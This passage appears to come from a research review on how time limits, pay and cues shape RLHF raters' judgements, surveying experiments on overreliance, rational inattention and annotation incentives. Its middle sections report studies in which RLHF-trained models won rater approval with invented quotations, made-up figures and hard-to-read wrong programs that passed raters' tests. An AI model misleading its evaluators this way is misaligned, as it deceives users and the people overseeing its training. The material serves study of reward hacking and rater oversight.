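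A rater who responds more strongly to tone when time is short is therefore not necessarily irrational. A careful statistician with less time to find other evidence would also rely more on the evidence she had. The two views predict different behavior when the rater learns that a cue is unreliable. If she treats confidence as evidence, she should discount it immediately, but if she follows it from habit, it may continue to sway her.

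People seem to fall between the two. Zhou and colleagues gave participants feedback after every question, and later made the system's confidence match its accuracy. On these later questions, participants who had first experienced misplaced confidence scored 86%, while those who had started with an underconfident system scored 98%. The early misplaced confidence had a lasting effect, which included making people slightly too willing to rely on hedged answers.

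Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*. Across two experiments, 89 people judged the direction of moving dots, saw an artificial adviser's judgement and confidence, and could then revise their answer. Two of the seven advisers were as accurate as the participant but expressed average confidence 20 percentage points higher or lower. Participants adjusted to the different advisers, which improved their accuracy, but they did not consistently apply what they knew about an adviser to each piece of advice. This was still true in the second experiment, where the researchers told participants about each adviser's characteristics and about their own. A warning that a model tends to sound too sure might therefore help raters without fully correcting their votes.

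## Do raters check harder when it pays?

The three views of the rater predict different responses when a correct choice pays more, so changing the reward is one way to tell them apart. Another is changing how much effort checking takes.

Suppose raters compare a sound answer with one that contains a hidden flaw. The table shows how often they should pick the sound answer when we change one factor at a time.

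| View of the rater | Larger bonus for a correct choice | Flaw easier to check |
|---|---|---|
| Rations attention by its cost | More often | More often |
| Works against a clock and already uses all her time | No change | More often |
| Judges by cues | Little change | Little change |

Only the bonus can distinguish the first two views. Making checks easier could lead to more checking under either view, because an easier check takes less effort for a rater who rations it and less time for a rater who is hurried.

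The cue view's prediction depends on how firm the rater's habits are. Students in Petty and Cacioppo's study paid more attention to the quality of arguments when the outcome might affect them, so two-route theories allow for some response to stakes, as long as people have time to think.

### Checking an AI system's route through a maze

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, varied both the effort of checking and the pay. Across five studies, 731 people solved mazes by choosing among four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong about one time in five. The researchers measured overreliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. Someone guessing at random would accept 25% of them.

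Some participants also saw the route to the suggested exit as an explanation. When the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could catch the error. The table gives the main results of the first four studies.

| What changed | Size of maze | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Larger maze, with no explanation | 10×10 to 25×25 | Rose |
| Highlighted route added | 10×10 or 25×25 | No detectable change |
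| Highlighted route added | 50×50 | Fell |
| Route written out ("left, up, right") instead of highlighted | 25×25 or 50×50 | Rose |
| Highlighted route turns blue after crossing a wall | 50×50 | Fell to zero |
| Bonus of $0.50 per correct maze instead of $0.01 | 50×50 | Fell |

The zero comes from only 15 people, who each saw about three wrong suggestions. In the fifth study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to follow and on explanations for harder mazes.

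The written directions come closest here to verifiable detail. They contained every step of the route, but participants had to trace each one on the maze. If detail worked as a cue, people who received the directions should have accepted more wrong suggestions than people who received no explanation, but they accepted about as many. Vasconcelos and colleagues think that earlier studies found no benefit from explanations because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task alone. Many justifications in AI answers probably have the same problem.

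The bonus study had 114 participants, who did half of their mazes at each bonus rate. Their basic pay was $4 for about 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. If the suggestion is right 80% of the time and a check always finds the truth, checking adds 0.2 × $0.50 = 10 cents to the expected bonus, which is what a participant earns in half a minute. At the lower rate, a check adds a fifth of a cent. A participant earns that in 0.6 seconds, which is far too little time to trace a route through a 50×50 maze.

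People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher, as predicted if they weigh the effort of checking against the reward. But the highlighted route had a larger effect than a fiftyfold increase in the bonus (coefficients of 2.47 and 0.93, from separate statistical models).

The study varied pay but not the time allowed, so it can't show what a bonus does under a tight time limit. Its explanations also always showed where the route went wrong, but training a model for approval wouldn't reward it for drawing a route that exposed its mistake.

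### Larger rewards in perception tasks

Economists have tested more directly whether attention has a fixed limit. In *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2026) reason that if a person has a fixed set of ways to learn, a larger reward can change which one she uses but can't add to the set. If two possibilities are equally likely and identifying either earns the same reward, her accuracy shouldn't depend on the size of that reward. The researchers checked this prediction in data from three earlier studies, including Dean and Neligh's.

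| Task | Reward for a correct answer | Accuracy | Evidence against a fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are more of these 100 balls red or blue? | 5% or 95% chance of $40 | 67% or 75% | Strong |
| Are three or four of these seven equations correct? | 5% or 95% chance of $40 | 83% or 84% | Not significant |
| Are there more seven-sided or nine-sided shapes? | 1% or 32% chance of $10 | 63% or 68% | Strong |

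Rewards clearly affected attention in two of the tasks, but not by much. Under the logit rule, a reward 19 times as large should multiply the log odds of a correct answer by 19. For a person who starts at 67% accuracy, the log odds would rise from 0.7 to about 13, and she would almost never be wrong. In the ball task, they rose only to 1.1. Averaging over people of different ability can hide part of the response, but Dean and Neligh's own analysis found the same shortfall. This weak response can't be a sign of cue-following, because the ball task had no confident tone or impressive length for people to follow.

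Of these tasks, the equations are most like checking the claims in an answer. People were already right 83% of the time at the lowest reward. That left little room for improvement, so the result doesn't establish a fixed limit either.

In the third study, larger rewards made people much better at counting dots but no better at judging the size of an angle. Careful counting gives the right number of dots, but Caplin and colleagues point out that people can't verify an angle by trying harder. Looking at it for longer may reveal nothing new. Similarly, a bonus won't help a rater who lacks the expertise to follow a proof unless she can learn what she needs or look it up.

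In the shapes task, too, larger rewards improved accuracy less when the task was harder, with the two shapes' counts differing by only one, than when one shape clearly outnumbered the other. If raters behave the same way, paying them more would help least with the flaws that are hardest to find, which raters in Gonçalves's model also give up on early.

Dean and Neligh set no time limit, so their results show only that when rewards are low, people often could give a task more attention than they do. A rater with 88 seconds left may not have any extra attention to give.

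### Does the reader react to the sender's incentives?

The persuasion models assume that the rater not only responds to pay but also understands what the sender gains by misleading her and adjusts her attention accordingly. Almog and Martin (2024) tested this in a game with 238 people. In *Rationally inattentive and strategically (Un)sophisticated*, Spurlino (2026) compares several such experiments, including this one, with his own.

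In the game, a product was worth either 100 or 50 points to a buyer, with equal probability. A product worth 100 always had a price of 50. For a product worth 50, the seller chose how often to charge 50 rather than 25. The buyer saw the price and could work out the value by adding up twenty numbers within two minutes.

Almog and Martin changed only what sellers received when a buyer refused. A seller who gets 20 points instead of nothing after a refusal has less to lose by overcharging.

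| | Seller gets 0 after a refusal | Seller gets 20 after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Low-value products at the high price | 44% | 55% |
| Buyers' estimate of that share | 51% | 62% |
| High-value products refused | 23.4% | 17.8% |
| Low-value products accepted at the high price | 18.2% | 13.7% |

Buyers' payoffs were the same in both versions, but buyers made fewer mistakes when sellers had more reason to mislead them. Buyers seem to have checked the numbers more carefully. If they had only become more suspicious, they would have refused more good products as well as more bad ones.

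The evidence is modest. The fall in bad purchases could be due to chance (p = 0.19). The error rate for both kinds of mistake combined fell by about 5 percentage points after adjusting for differences between the groups. This drop is significant only at the 10% level once the analysis allows for each person making several decisions.

The result is also evidence against the entropy cost. Under that cost, buyers should have refused more good products when overcharging became more common, because they would need the same degree of certainty to refuse and would reach it more often. They refused fewer, so their attention responded to the sender's incentives, but not in the way the usual formula predicts.

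Buyers in this game were well placed to understand the sellers, because everyone had played as a seller first and had practised buying against their own pricing strategy. In Spurlino's experiment, people had the harder task of working out how much the other side knew.

His 100 participants played in pairs. Each player looked at a grid of red and blue dots to judge which player a proposed deal would favour. If both accepted, the favoured player got 90 points and the other got 10. If either refused, both got 30. The grids varied in difficulty. A player should be more wary when her opponent has an easy grid, because the opponent will then accept mostly deals that are bad for her.

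Players responded strongly to the difficulty of their own grid. They accepted good deals about 50 percentage points more often than bad ones when their grid was easy, and 15 points more often when it was hard. But 95 of the 100 players barely reacted to the difficulty of their opponent's grid. They expected an opponent with an easy grid to accept good deals only 26 points more often than bad ones, about half the true difference. They did adjust when they played against a computer whose strategy they could see.

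The players in that experiment could adjust their attention but couldn't predict what their opponents knew. A rater has the same difficulty judging whether a model's answer sounds confident because it is well supported or because training rewards confidence.

People may also misjudge why a message is hard to read. In *Complex Disclosure* (2022), senders had to report truthfully but could choose how complicated to make the report. They chose complicated reports more than half the time, and this helped them because receivers made systematic mistakes about these reports. The analysis suggests that receivers either didn't see why a sender would complicate a report or overestimated their ability to understand one.

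### Random carelessness and shared error

If raters do check less when it doesn't pay, the effect on training depends on how they choose when they aren't checking. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assume that an annotator treats each comparison carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. If careful annotators pick answer A with probability p, then

P(A chosen) = ηp + (1 − η)/2

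In their model, the annotator chooses η by weighing her expected pay against the effort of working carefully. The model assumes that annotators respond to pay, so it is not evidence that real annotators do.

Liu and colleagues cite reports that more than 20% of the preferences in many datasets are noisy, which gives a rough idea of how low η could be. If 20% of labels were wrong and every error came from a coin flip, annotators would be guessing on 40% of comparisons, because half of all guesses are right by luck. η would then be 0.6. Real disagreement and honest mistakes must account for some of the noise, so the true η would be higher.

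A careless rater may follow the more confident tone rather than guess at random, which would favour neither answer. In the following illustration, raters choose between a sound, hedged answer and a flawed, confident one. Careful raters pick the hedged one 90% of the time, and raters who go by tone pick it 20% of the time.

| Share of comparisons judged carefully (η) | Sound answer's votes if the rest are coin flips | Sound answer's votes if the rest go by tone |
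|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 58% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 55% |
| 0.8 | 82% | 76% |

If raters flip a coin when they don't check, the sound answer wins however careless they are, and collecting more labels makes up for the noise. If they go by tone instead, the sound answer loses once η falls below about 0.43, and more labels only make the wrong result more certain. A bonus that raised η from 0.2 to 0.5 would make the reward model more precise if raters flip coins, and would make it rank the sound answer higher if they go by tone.

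Raters can also err together because they work under the same conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) that sustained strain shifts what raters prefer. Strained raters might, for example, favour replies that offer immediate, intense emotional validation. If 60% of rested raters prefer a more measured reply but only 40% of strained ones do, and strained raters supply 70% of the labels, the measured reply is preferred in only 46% of them. Collecting more labels from the same mix of raters would not correct this.

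Correlated errors among raters also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. If the errors of 1,000 raters have a pairwise correlation of just 0.01, the average of their ratings is about as precise as the average from 91 independent raters.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present all this as an untested hypothesis. They note that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from workers who moderate harmful content, not from people who rank answers, although the same workers may do both. A short timer imposed on a whole workforce could also push everyone towards the same cue, even if nobody is distressed.

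### What would decide between the views

The maze and perception studies are strong evidence that people's attention can respond to reward, but they don't show how raters respond. Their tasks had one right answer and took far less reading than a pair of long answers. The studies also paid people for being correct, which ordinary annotation often doesn't do. None of the studies varied the reward while also giving people too little time for the task.

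An experiment with working raters could test whether they check more carefully when correct choices earn a bonus. Each rater would compare pairs of 400-word answers, one sound and one with a flaw that takes about three minutes to confirm. The researchers would randomly assign raters to a large bonus for correct choices or no bonus, and to a limit of five or fifteen minutes per comparison. They would also write a confident and a hedged version of each flawed answer and show each rater one at random.

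If raters limit their attention only because it takes effort, the bonus should improve their choices under both time limits, since they could concentrate harder even in five minutes. If time is the constraint, the bonus should help with fifteen minutes but not with five. If they judge by cues, it should have little effect under either limit, and the confident version of the flawed answer should still get more votes than the hedged one.

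The bonus for a correct rating would have to be large to make checking worthwhile. A rater who earns $1 a minute gives up $3 by spending three minutes on a check. If the check raises her chance of being right from 60% to 95%, it pays only when the bonus exceeds $3/0.35, or about $8.60. A ten-cent bonus would probably not change how she rates, whichever view is right.

The experiment would also need roughly 500 independent judgments for each combination of bonus and time limit to reliably detect an improvement as small as the one in the ball task, from 67% to 75%. It would need more if each rater contributed several judgments.

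## Do raters approve more wrong answers when time is short?

Raters with less time will probably make more mistakes, but random mistakes teach a model little. A model learns to mislead if hurried raters keep approving the same kinds of wrong answer. A common measure of this is the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters approve.

### Noise and one-sided error

A higher false positive rate doesn't by itself show that hurried raters have become more inclined to approve answers. Suppose a rater judges 100 correct answers and 100 wrong ones. The table shows two ways a shorter time limit could affect her judgments.

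| Rater's situation | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Discrimination d′ | Bias c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of time | 80 | 20 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Little time, more noise | 65 | 35 | 0.77 | 0 |
| Little time, one-sided error | 80 | 35 | 1.23 | −0.23 |

In the second row, the rater guesses on half of the answers. Her false positive rate is 35% in both hurried cases, so only the rate at which she approves correct answers distinguishes them.

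The last two columns use signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two things apart from her general inclination to say yes. If H is the share of correct answers she approves and F is her false positive rate,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is about 0.84. A negative c means she leans towards approval.

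Noise can still lead raters to approve more wrong answers and fewer correct ones. In the running example, with 300 correct answers and 700 wrong ones, it would raise the number of wrong answers approved from 140 to 245 and cut the number of correct answers approved from 240 to 195. But more labels would still recover the right ranking, as they would with raters who flip a coin when they don't check.

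Averages can also hide the errors that matter most for training. Suppose half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones sound confident, and the rest are hedged. A hurried rater might approve them at these rates:

| | Confident | Hedged | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85% | 45% | 65% |
| Wrong answers | 55% | 15% | 35% |

The averages match the noise row in the first table exactly. Yet she approves confident wrong answers more often than hedged correct ones.

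### Wrong answers before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model's wrong answers more convincing. They used two tasks:

- QuALITY is a set of questions about long passages. The model chose one of two answers and argued for it. Raters then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with the passage in front of them. The 35 raters came from the freelance site Upwork, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students.
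- APPS is a set of programming problems. Ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether the model's program was correct, and could write tests and run it.

For each task, raters judged outputs from the model before and after RLHF on 250 questions, without knowing which version had produced each output. They also had a financial reason to be accurate, since a correct judgement on QuALITY paid $3 and a wrong one $1.50.

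The researchers trained the QuALITY model once with a reward model that had learned from people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and once with a reward model that had learned from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
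|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rate rose by up to 24.1 points on QuALITY and by 18.3 points on APPS. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. The share of correct answers barely changed, so raters were approving more answers without getting better ones.

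Most of the extra errors that came with training were wrong approvals. Based on the first two columns, if correctness had stayed the same, wrong approvals would account for about 70% of the extra errors in the first row and nearly all of them in the other two.

Wen and colleagues compared two versions of a model under one time limit, so their results don't show the effect of time. Measuring that effect would require showing the same answers to raters under at least two limits. Everyone who judged solutions in Kirchner and colleagues' prover–verifier experiment also worked under a time limit.

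Hurried labels also cannot explain the largest rise, because the judgements used to train that reward model came from an earlier study in which people were told to do their best and had no time limit. Only the raters who later evaluated the trained model were hurried.

The raters were short of time. The QuALITY passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,750 words, which would take about 16 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Raters had three minutes and used all of it for both versions of the model. On APPS they had 600 seconds, and spent an average of 540 on programs the model wrote before training and 558 on programs it wrote afterward.

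The persuasive answers do not fit well with the part of the conjecture that predicts brief justifications. The trained model's arguments often cited invented or selectively chosen evidence. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer with made-up quotations that named researchers and gave precise economic figures, and a rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Such details look verifiable, and raters could check them against the passage, but they had only three minutes, which left little time to do so.

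The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. Raters had to rely more on tests, and the programs often passed all three to five tests a rater wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clearer layout let raters find the mistake easily.

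### The dispute over the training setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the code behind these results and argue that faults in the code made misleading answers far more likely than ordinary training would.

Their main objection is that during training on QuALITY, the reward model was given the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the passage. It couldn't check whether the argument was true, so it could reward only how convincing the argument sounded.

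The code cut the passage to a few hundred tokens before the model in training saw it. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages and estimate that 86% to 88% of them didn't contain enough information to settle the question. A model that can't find the right answer can still raise its reward by guessing and defending the guess well. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

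The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. This may have encouraged the model to write dense programs, which are harder for people to read.

Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three experiments, the one that used Chatbot Arena votes. They first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, had the model reason before answering, and gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. Finally, they kept the newer model and the reasoning but removed the passage again.

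| Setup | Accuracy after training | Did reward rise while accuracy fell? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | About 50%, from about 52% | Yes |
| Newer model, reasoning first, full passage | 72%, from 49% | No |
| Newer model, reasoning first, text missing | Little better than chance | No |

The second row shows that a model with access to the evidence can learn to be right instead of merely persuasive. Chandna and colleagues attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing text, but the third row shows that the pattern did not return when they removed the text again. The older model or the order of answering must also have played a part. They point out that a result that depends on such details is fragile, whichever detail was responsible.

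They did not repeat the study with human raters or rerun the other two experiments. The false positive rates that Wen and colleagues measured therefore still describe how people judged those particular models. The dispute is over whether normal training would produce models like them.

The critics accept that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in deployed systems trained on feedback from users. But they question how strong the effect is when developers train on labels from paid annotators, and they think the reported effects are probably much too large.

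Chandna and colleagues report that the paper's authors told them the reward models' flaws were intentional, because human evaluators also work with limited information. The first author added that the judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole passage either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other ways to assess an argument, and that the paper doesn't mention this design choice.

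The defence is partly convincing here, because a reward model that isn't given the passage resembles a rater with no time to open it. The defence doesn't justify shortening the passage for the model in training, though, because a hurried rater may fail to reward a correct answer but doesn't prevent the model from finding one.

### The same task with and without a timer

Experiments on AI-assisted decisions come closer to isolating the effect of time. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) gave people logic puzzles that involved choosing a medicine for a sick alien by applying a list of rules. An AI system recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. It explained its recommendation by naming an intermediate symptom that led to it.

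In their second experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes each. Half the conditions showed timers, including one that counted down a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle, though people could go over it. The table shows the averages without and with timers. An acceptable but inferior choice earned half credit for accuracy.

| When people saw the recommendation | Time per puzzle | Accuracy | Inferior or wrong recommendations followed |
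|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 86 → 44 seconds | 66% → 51% | – |
| Before answering | 76 → 41 seconds | 77% → 74% | 41% → 59% |
| After giving a first answer | 79 → 55 seconds | 79% → 76% | 36% → 44% |

The rise from 41% to 59% is statistically significant (p = 0.008), and random guessing can't explain it. In a puzzle with five medicines, someone picking at random would match a bad recommendation only about 20% of the time, so more guessing would have lowered the figure.

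Following the AI was also a reasonable response to the timer, and a rater who rations attention would do the same. The AI's recommendations scored 70% on average, while hurried people working alone scored 51%. By relying on the AI more, people missed some of its errors that they might have caught, but avoided many of their own.

Deferring to a usually correct system is sensible for a doctor, who will usually get a correct diagnosis. But the same deference from a rater may be useless to a developer, because accepting the answer she is judging adds no information about whether it is right.

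An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, with 159 people, found a smaller increase that could be due to chance (51% to 56%, p = 0.13). Participants alternated between timed and untimed blocks, four in all, and after working against a timer they stayed fast without one. This makes the timer's effect harder to measure, and it suggests that raters may carry hurried habits into untimed work.

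Less time doesn't always make people rely more on AI. *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) reports experiments in which people gave an initial answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final decision. They were more likely to follow the suggestion when they had longer to make the final decision. Shortening the earlier stage, when they first looked at the problem, had different effects on different tasks.

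Hurried people may stay with whichever answer they already have in mind, which would explain both sets of results. That answer was the AI's in Swaroop and colleagues' main comparison and the participants' own in Cao and colleagues' final stage. In the choice rule, time pressure would then give the default more weight. Rating usually resembles Swaroop and colleagues' comparison, because few raters solve the problem themselves before they read the AI's answer.

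Experts show a similar but weaker tendency. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. They had a time limit for half of the images in each session. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold used in genetic testing.

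In about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert whose unaided estimate was right gave a wrong one after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened no more often under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), an earlier report on the experiment, reports 38 such cases and 29 in which the AI's estimate led an expert to correct a mistake. With only 38 cases across the two conditions, the experiment could have missed a substantial difference in frequency.

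The AI's estimate carried more weight under the time limit, although experts' own earlier estimates still mattered slightly more. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a related analysis, reports average reliance on the AI of 0.49 without a time limit and 0.55 with one, on a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it). If people defer more to both right and wrong advice, they will approve more wrong answers without developing a particular preference for them.

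The clearest evidence that time pressure adds only noise to judgments comes from news headlines. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, people judged whether headlines were true. Their accuracy was 72.7% without time pressure and 69.6% with it. The estimate of their ability to tell true headlines from false ones fell from 1.44 to 1.17, but their general tendency to call headlines true did not change.

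Hurried people in that study must have accepted more false headlines and rejected more true ones, which is a mild form of the second row of the first table. But headlines offer almost no justification, and their writers had not been trained on these readers' choices. The result is also an average across headlines, so particular kinds of false headline could still have benefited from haste.

The experiments suggest that people with less time are worse at telling right answers from wrong ones and, when an AI's answer comes first, more likely to accept it. This tendency to accept matters less when a rater compares two AI answers, because it benefits both and so mostly cancels out. Time pressure would mislead training only if it helped the worse answer more than the better one, and none of these experiments measured that.

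### Training one model on fast labels and another on slow ones

None of these studies trained models on fast and slow labels from the same raters and then compared the models' justifications. Such an experiment would test the conjecture directly.

Each rater would compare pairs of 400-word answers to questions with known solutions, with a limit of five minutes for some pairs and fifteen for others. Different raters would label each pair under the two limits, so nobody would judge the same pair twice. Hurried habits can persist, so raters should work under the two limits on separate days, with half of them starting under each limit.

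The researchers would then train copies of one starting model on the two sets of labels. Both the model and the reward model would need all the material required to answer the questions, to avoid the problems that Chandna and colleagues identified.

Separating noise from one-sided error requires a third set of labels. Suppose raters pick the correct answer 80% of the time with fifteen minutes and 70% of the time with five. Reversing a random sixth of the fifteen-minute labels would lower their accuracy to 70% too. This altered set and the five-minute set would then contain the same number of mistakes, so any remaining difference between models trained on them must come from which mistakes hurried raters make.

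Without this control, readers could mistake the effect of noisy ratings for a change in style. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if raters prefer one answer to another 70% of the time instead of 80%, the score difference shrinks from 1.39 to 0.85. With the same penalty for drifting from the original model, smaller score differences would change the model's answers less, including their tone and length.

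| What limits the raters | Expected result of fast labels, compared with the altered slow labels |
|---|---|
| The effort of attention | Little difference, because raters who find checking tiring would often stop before five minutes anyway |
| The clock | More hidden flaws, fewer visible ones, and less evidence that takes minutes to check |
| Reliance on cues | More confident wording in correct and wrong answers alike, and possibly greater length |
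| Random error alone | No difference |

Length would be especially informative because the conjecture predicts shorter justifications from models trained on fast labels, while the cue view allows for longer ones. The researchers should also count the sources and figures in each answer and check how many are accurate, since long answers full of invented references would contradict the conjecture's claim about length but confirm its claim about verification.

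Finally, new raters would judge wrong answers from each model under both time limits. If the fast-label model's mistakes fooled only the raters with five minutes, the model would have learned to exploit their lack of time. If those mistakes also fooled raters with fifteen minutes, it would have learned to persuade raters in ways that extra time alone doesn't prevent.

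## What would change the incentive: slower labels, audits or narrower questions

A developer hiring raters today has to choose a time limit, a pay scheme and a question to ask them without knowing which of the three views of the rater is right, and each view leads to different advice.

| View of the rater | Most promising change | Likely waste of money |
|---|---|---|
| Rations attention by its cost | Pay for correct choices, or make checking easier | A longer limit that she won't use |
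| Works against a clock | Allow more time for each comparison | A bonus for accuracy |
| Judges by cues | Remove the cues, or make her say what is wrong | More labels of the same kind |

Pay also has to suit the time limit. If a rater earns a fixed sum per comparison, a longer limit lets her slow down, but her pay gives her no reason to.

### Many fast labels or a few slow ones

When raters spend longer on each label, the same money buys fewer labels. A developer who can pay for H hours of rating gets H/t labels if each comparison takes t hours. The attention multiplier, β(t), depends on the time allowed.

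When two answers differ by a small gap δ and raters have no default, the share who pick the better one is about 1/2 + β(t)δ/4. A single vote has a variance of about 1/4. Each label therefore adds (β(t)/4)² / (1/4), or β(t)²/4, to the precision with which the developer can estimate δ. (Precision here is one divided by the variance of the estimate, which statisticians call Fisher information.) Over the whole budget,

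total information ≈ (H/t) × β(t)²/4

The best time limit maximizes β(t)²/t, so it depends on how quickly attention improves with time. The table compares three possibilities for a budget of 100 hours. Each row sets the information from five-minute labels at 100.

| How β grows | 5 minutes (1,200 labels) | 10 minutes (600 labels) | 15 minutes (400 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the square root of time | 100 | 100 | 100 |
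| With the square root of the time left after 3.5 minutes of reading | 100 | 217 | 256 |
| Not at all after five minutes | 100 | 50 | 33 |

The first row describes a rater who gathers evidence steadily from the first second, as in the deadline model. Quadrupling her time per label doubles β, which quadruples the value of each label. She produces a quarter as many labels, so their total value stays the same.

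In the second row, the rater has to read 850 words before she can judge anything. With a five-minute limit, reading takes up 70% of the budget, so slower labels do much better. The third row applies to a rater who learns everything she will learn from one read, because she judges by cues or lacks the expertise to go further. Paying her to spend longer on each label only reduces the number of labels.

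Most raters probably combine all three, learning little while they read, then more, then nothing new. The best limit is the point where β levels off, which can be abrupt. If the only useful evidence about a flaw comes from a three-minute check after 3.5 minutes of reading, the best limit is 6.5 minutes. A six-minute limit yields almost nothing about that flaw, and a 13-minute limit yields half as much per hour as the best one. A developer could look for this point by giving different raters comparisons with known answers under several time limits and recording how long they take.

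The formula holds only for small gaps. A vote between two answers carries at most one bit, so extra time on an obvious flaw is wasted under any of these assumptions.

### What the formula leaves out

Precision doesn't help if raters tend to pick the worse answer, as in the earlier example where only 44% picked the better one. If that 44% was with five minutes and β grows with the square root of time, the share rises to 50% with 20 minutes and 56% with 45. Under the formula, all three time limits are equally informative, but with five minutes the developer gets 1,200 labels, most of which favour the worse answer.

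The formula also treats the answers as fixed, but training changes them. Suppose the visible, hidden and buried flaws from the second view are equally common at first, and training removes any flaw that raters catch at least three-quarters of the time.

| | Labels after 10 seconds of weighing evidence | Labels after 300 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 70% | 86% |
| Flaws that remain after training | Hidden and buried | Buried |
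| Accuracy on the flaws that remain | 57% | 64% |

Slow labels produce a better model here, but they too lose most of their accuracy as training removes the flaws that slow raters can detect. Training may also replace visible flaws with hidden ones, as when the programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment became harder to read. Developers therefore need to measure β again on the newest answers, because a single measurement on the starting model's answers will overestimate how much fast labels reveal later.

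Mixing in a few slow labels makes little difference to the reward. If a tenth of labels come from the 300-second raters and the rest from the ten-second ones, the sound answer is preferred to the one with the hidden flaw 66% of the time, up from 62%. A small sample of slow labels is more useful as a warning. If the slow raters increasingly disagree with the fast ones as training goes on, the model is probably exploiting the time limit.

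These changes help only if lack of time is what limits raters. A model trained on slower labels can still be rewarded for justifications whose flaws take longer than the new limit to find, and for any cue that raters trust however much time they have.

### Paying for effort that nobody can see

If raters could check more carefully but don't, economists call the problem moral hazard. The developer sees a rater's votes but not how closely she read. A common remedy is to mix in golden questions, which are comparisons whose right answer the developer already knows, and pay a bonus to raters who get enough of them right.

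Suppose reading carefully raises a rater's accuracy on golden questions from 80% to 95%, and she would want $5 for the extra effort over a whole batch. If the batch has two golden questions and she must get both right to earn a bonus, careful reading raises her chance of earning it from 64% to 90%, so the extra effort is worthwhile only if the bonus is above about $19. With 20 golden questions and a pass mark of 18, careful reading raises her chance from 21% to 92%, and a bonus of $7 is enough.

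Real raters can also choose a level of effort between careless and careful. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) model this in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, where the rater chooses her effort on a continuous scale. In one version of the model, effort multiplies the quality gap in the Bradley–Terry formula, as β does. The developer estimates her effort from n golden questions and pays the bonus if the estimate is high enough. The developer's loss from not seeing her effort is the difference between what it gets and what it would get if it could observe effort and pay for it directly.

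This loss shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n) because the rater adjusts her effort. If her effort were fixed safely above the standard, her chance of failing by bad luck would fall exponentially as n grew, and the loss would vanish quickly. But a rater who is almost sure to pass can save work by easing off until she is just far enough above the standard for the remaining risk to be worth taking. Some risk of failure therefore persists, and since most people dislike risk, the developer has to pay them more to accept it.

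In their related paper on preference annotators, Liu and colleagues compare the pass-or-fail bonus with pay that rises steadily with the number of audited labels that pass. With rising pay, the loss shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of labels audited, and they prove that no contract can improve on that rate. Going from 25 audited labels to 100 would cut the loss by about 58% under a bonus and 75% under rising pay, though these figures are rough because they come from long-run rates. But a bonus lets the developer set a definite standard, whereas rising pay gives the developer less control over how much effort raters choose.

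The loss comes entirely from raters' dislike of risk. If a rater cared only about her average pay, auditing a single label would be enough in this model. Raters who depend on this income probably dislike risk, which favours many small rewards over one large bonus.

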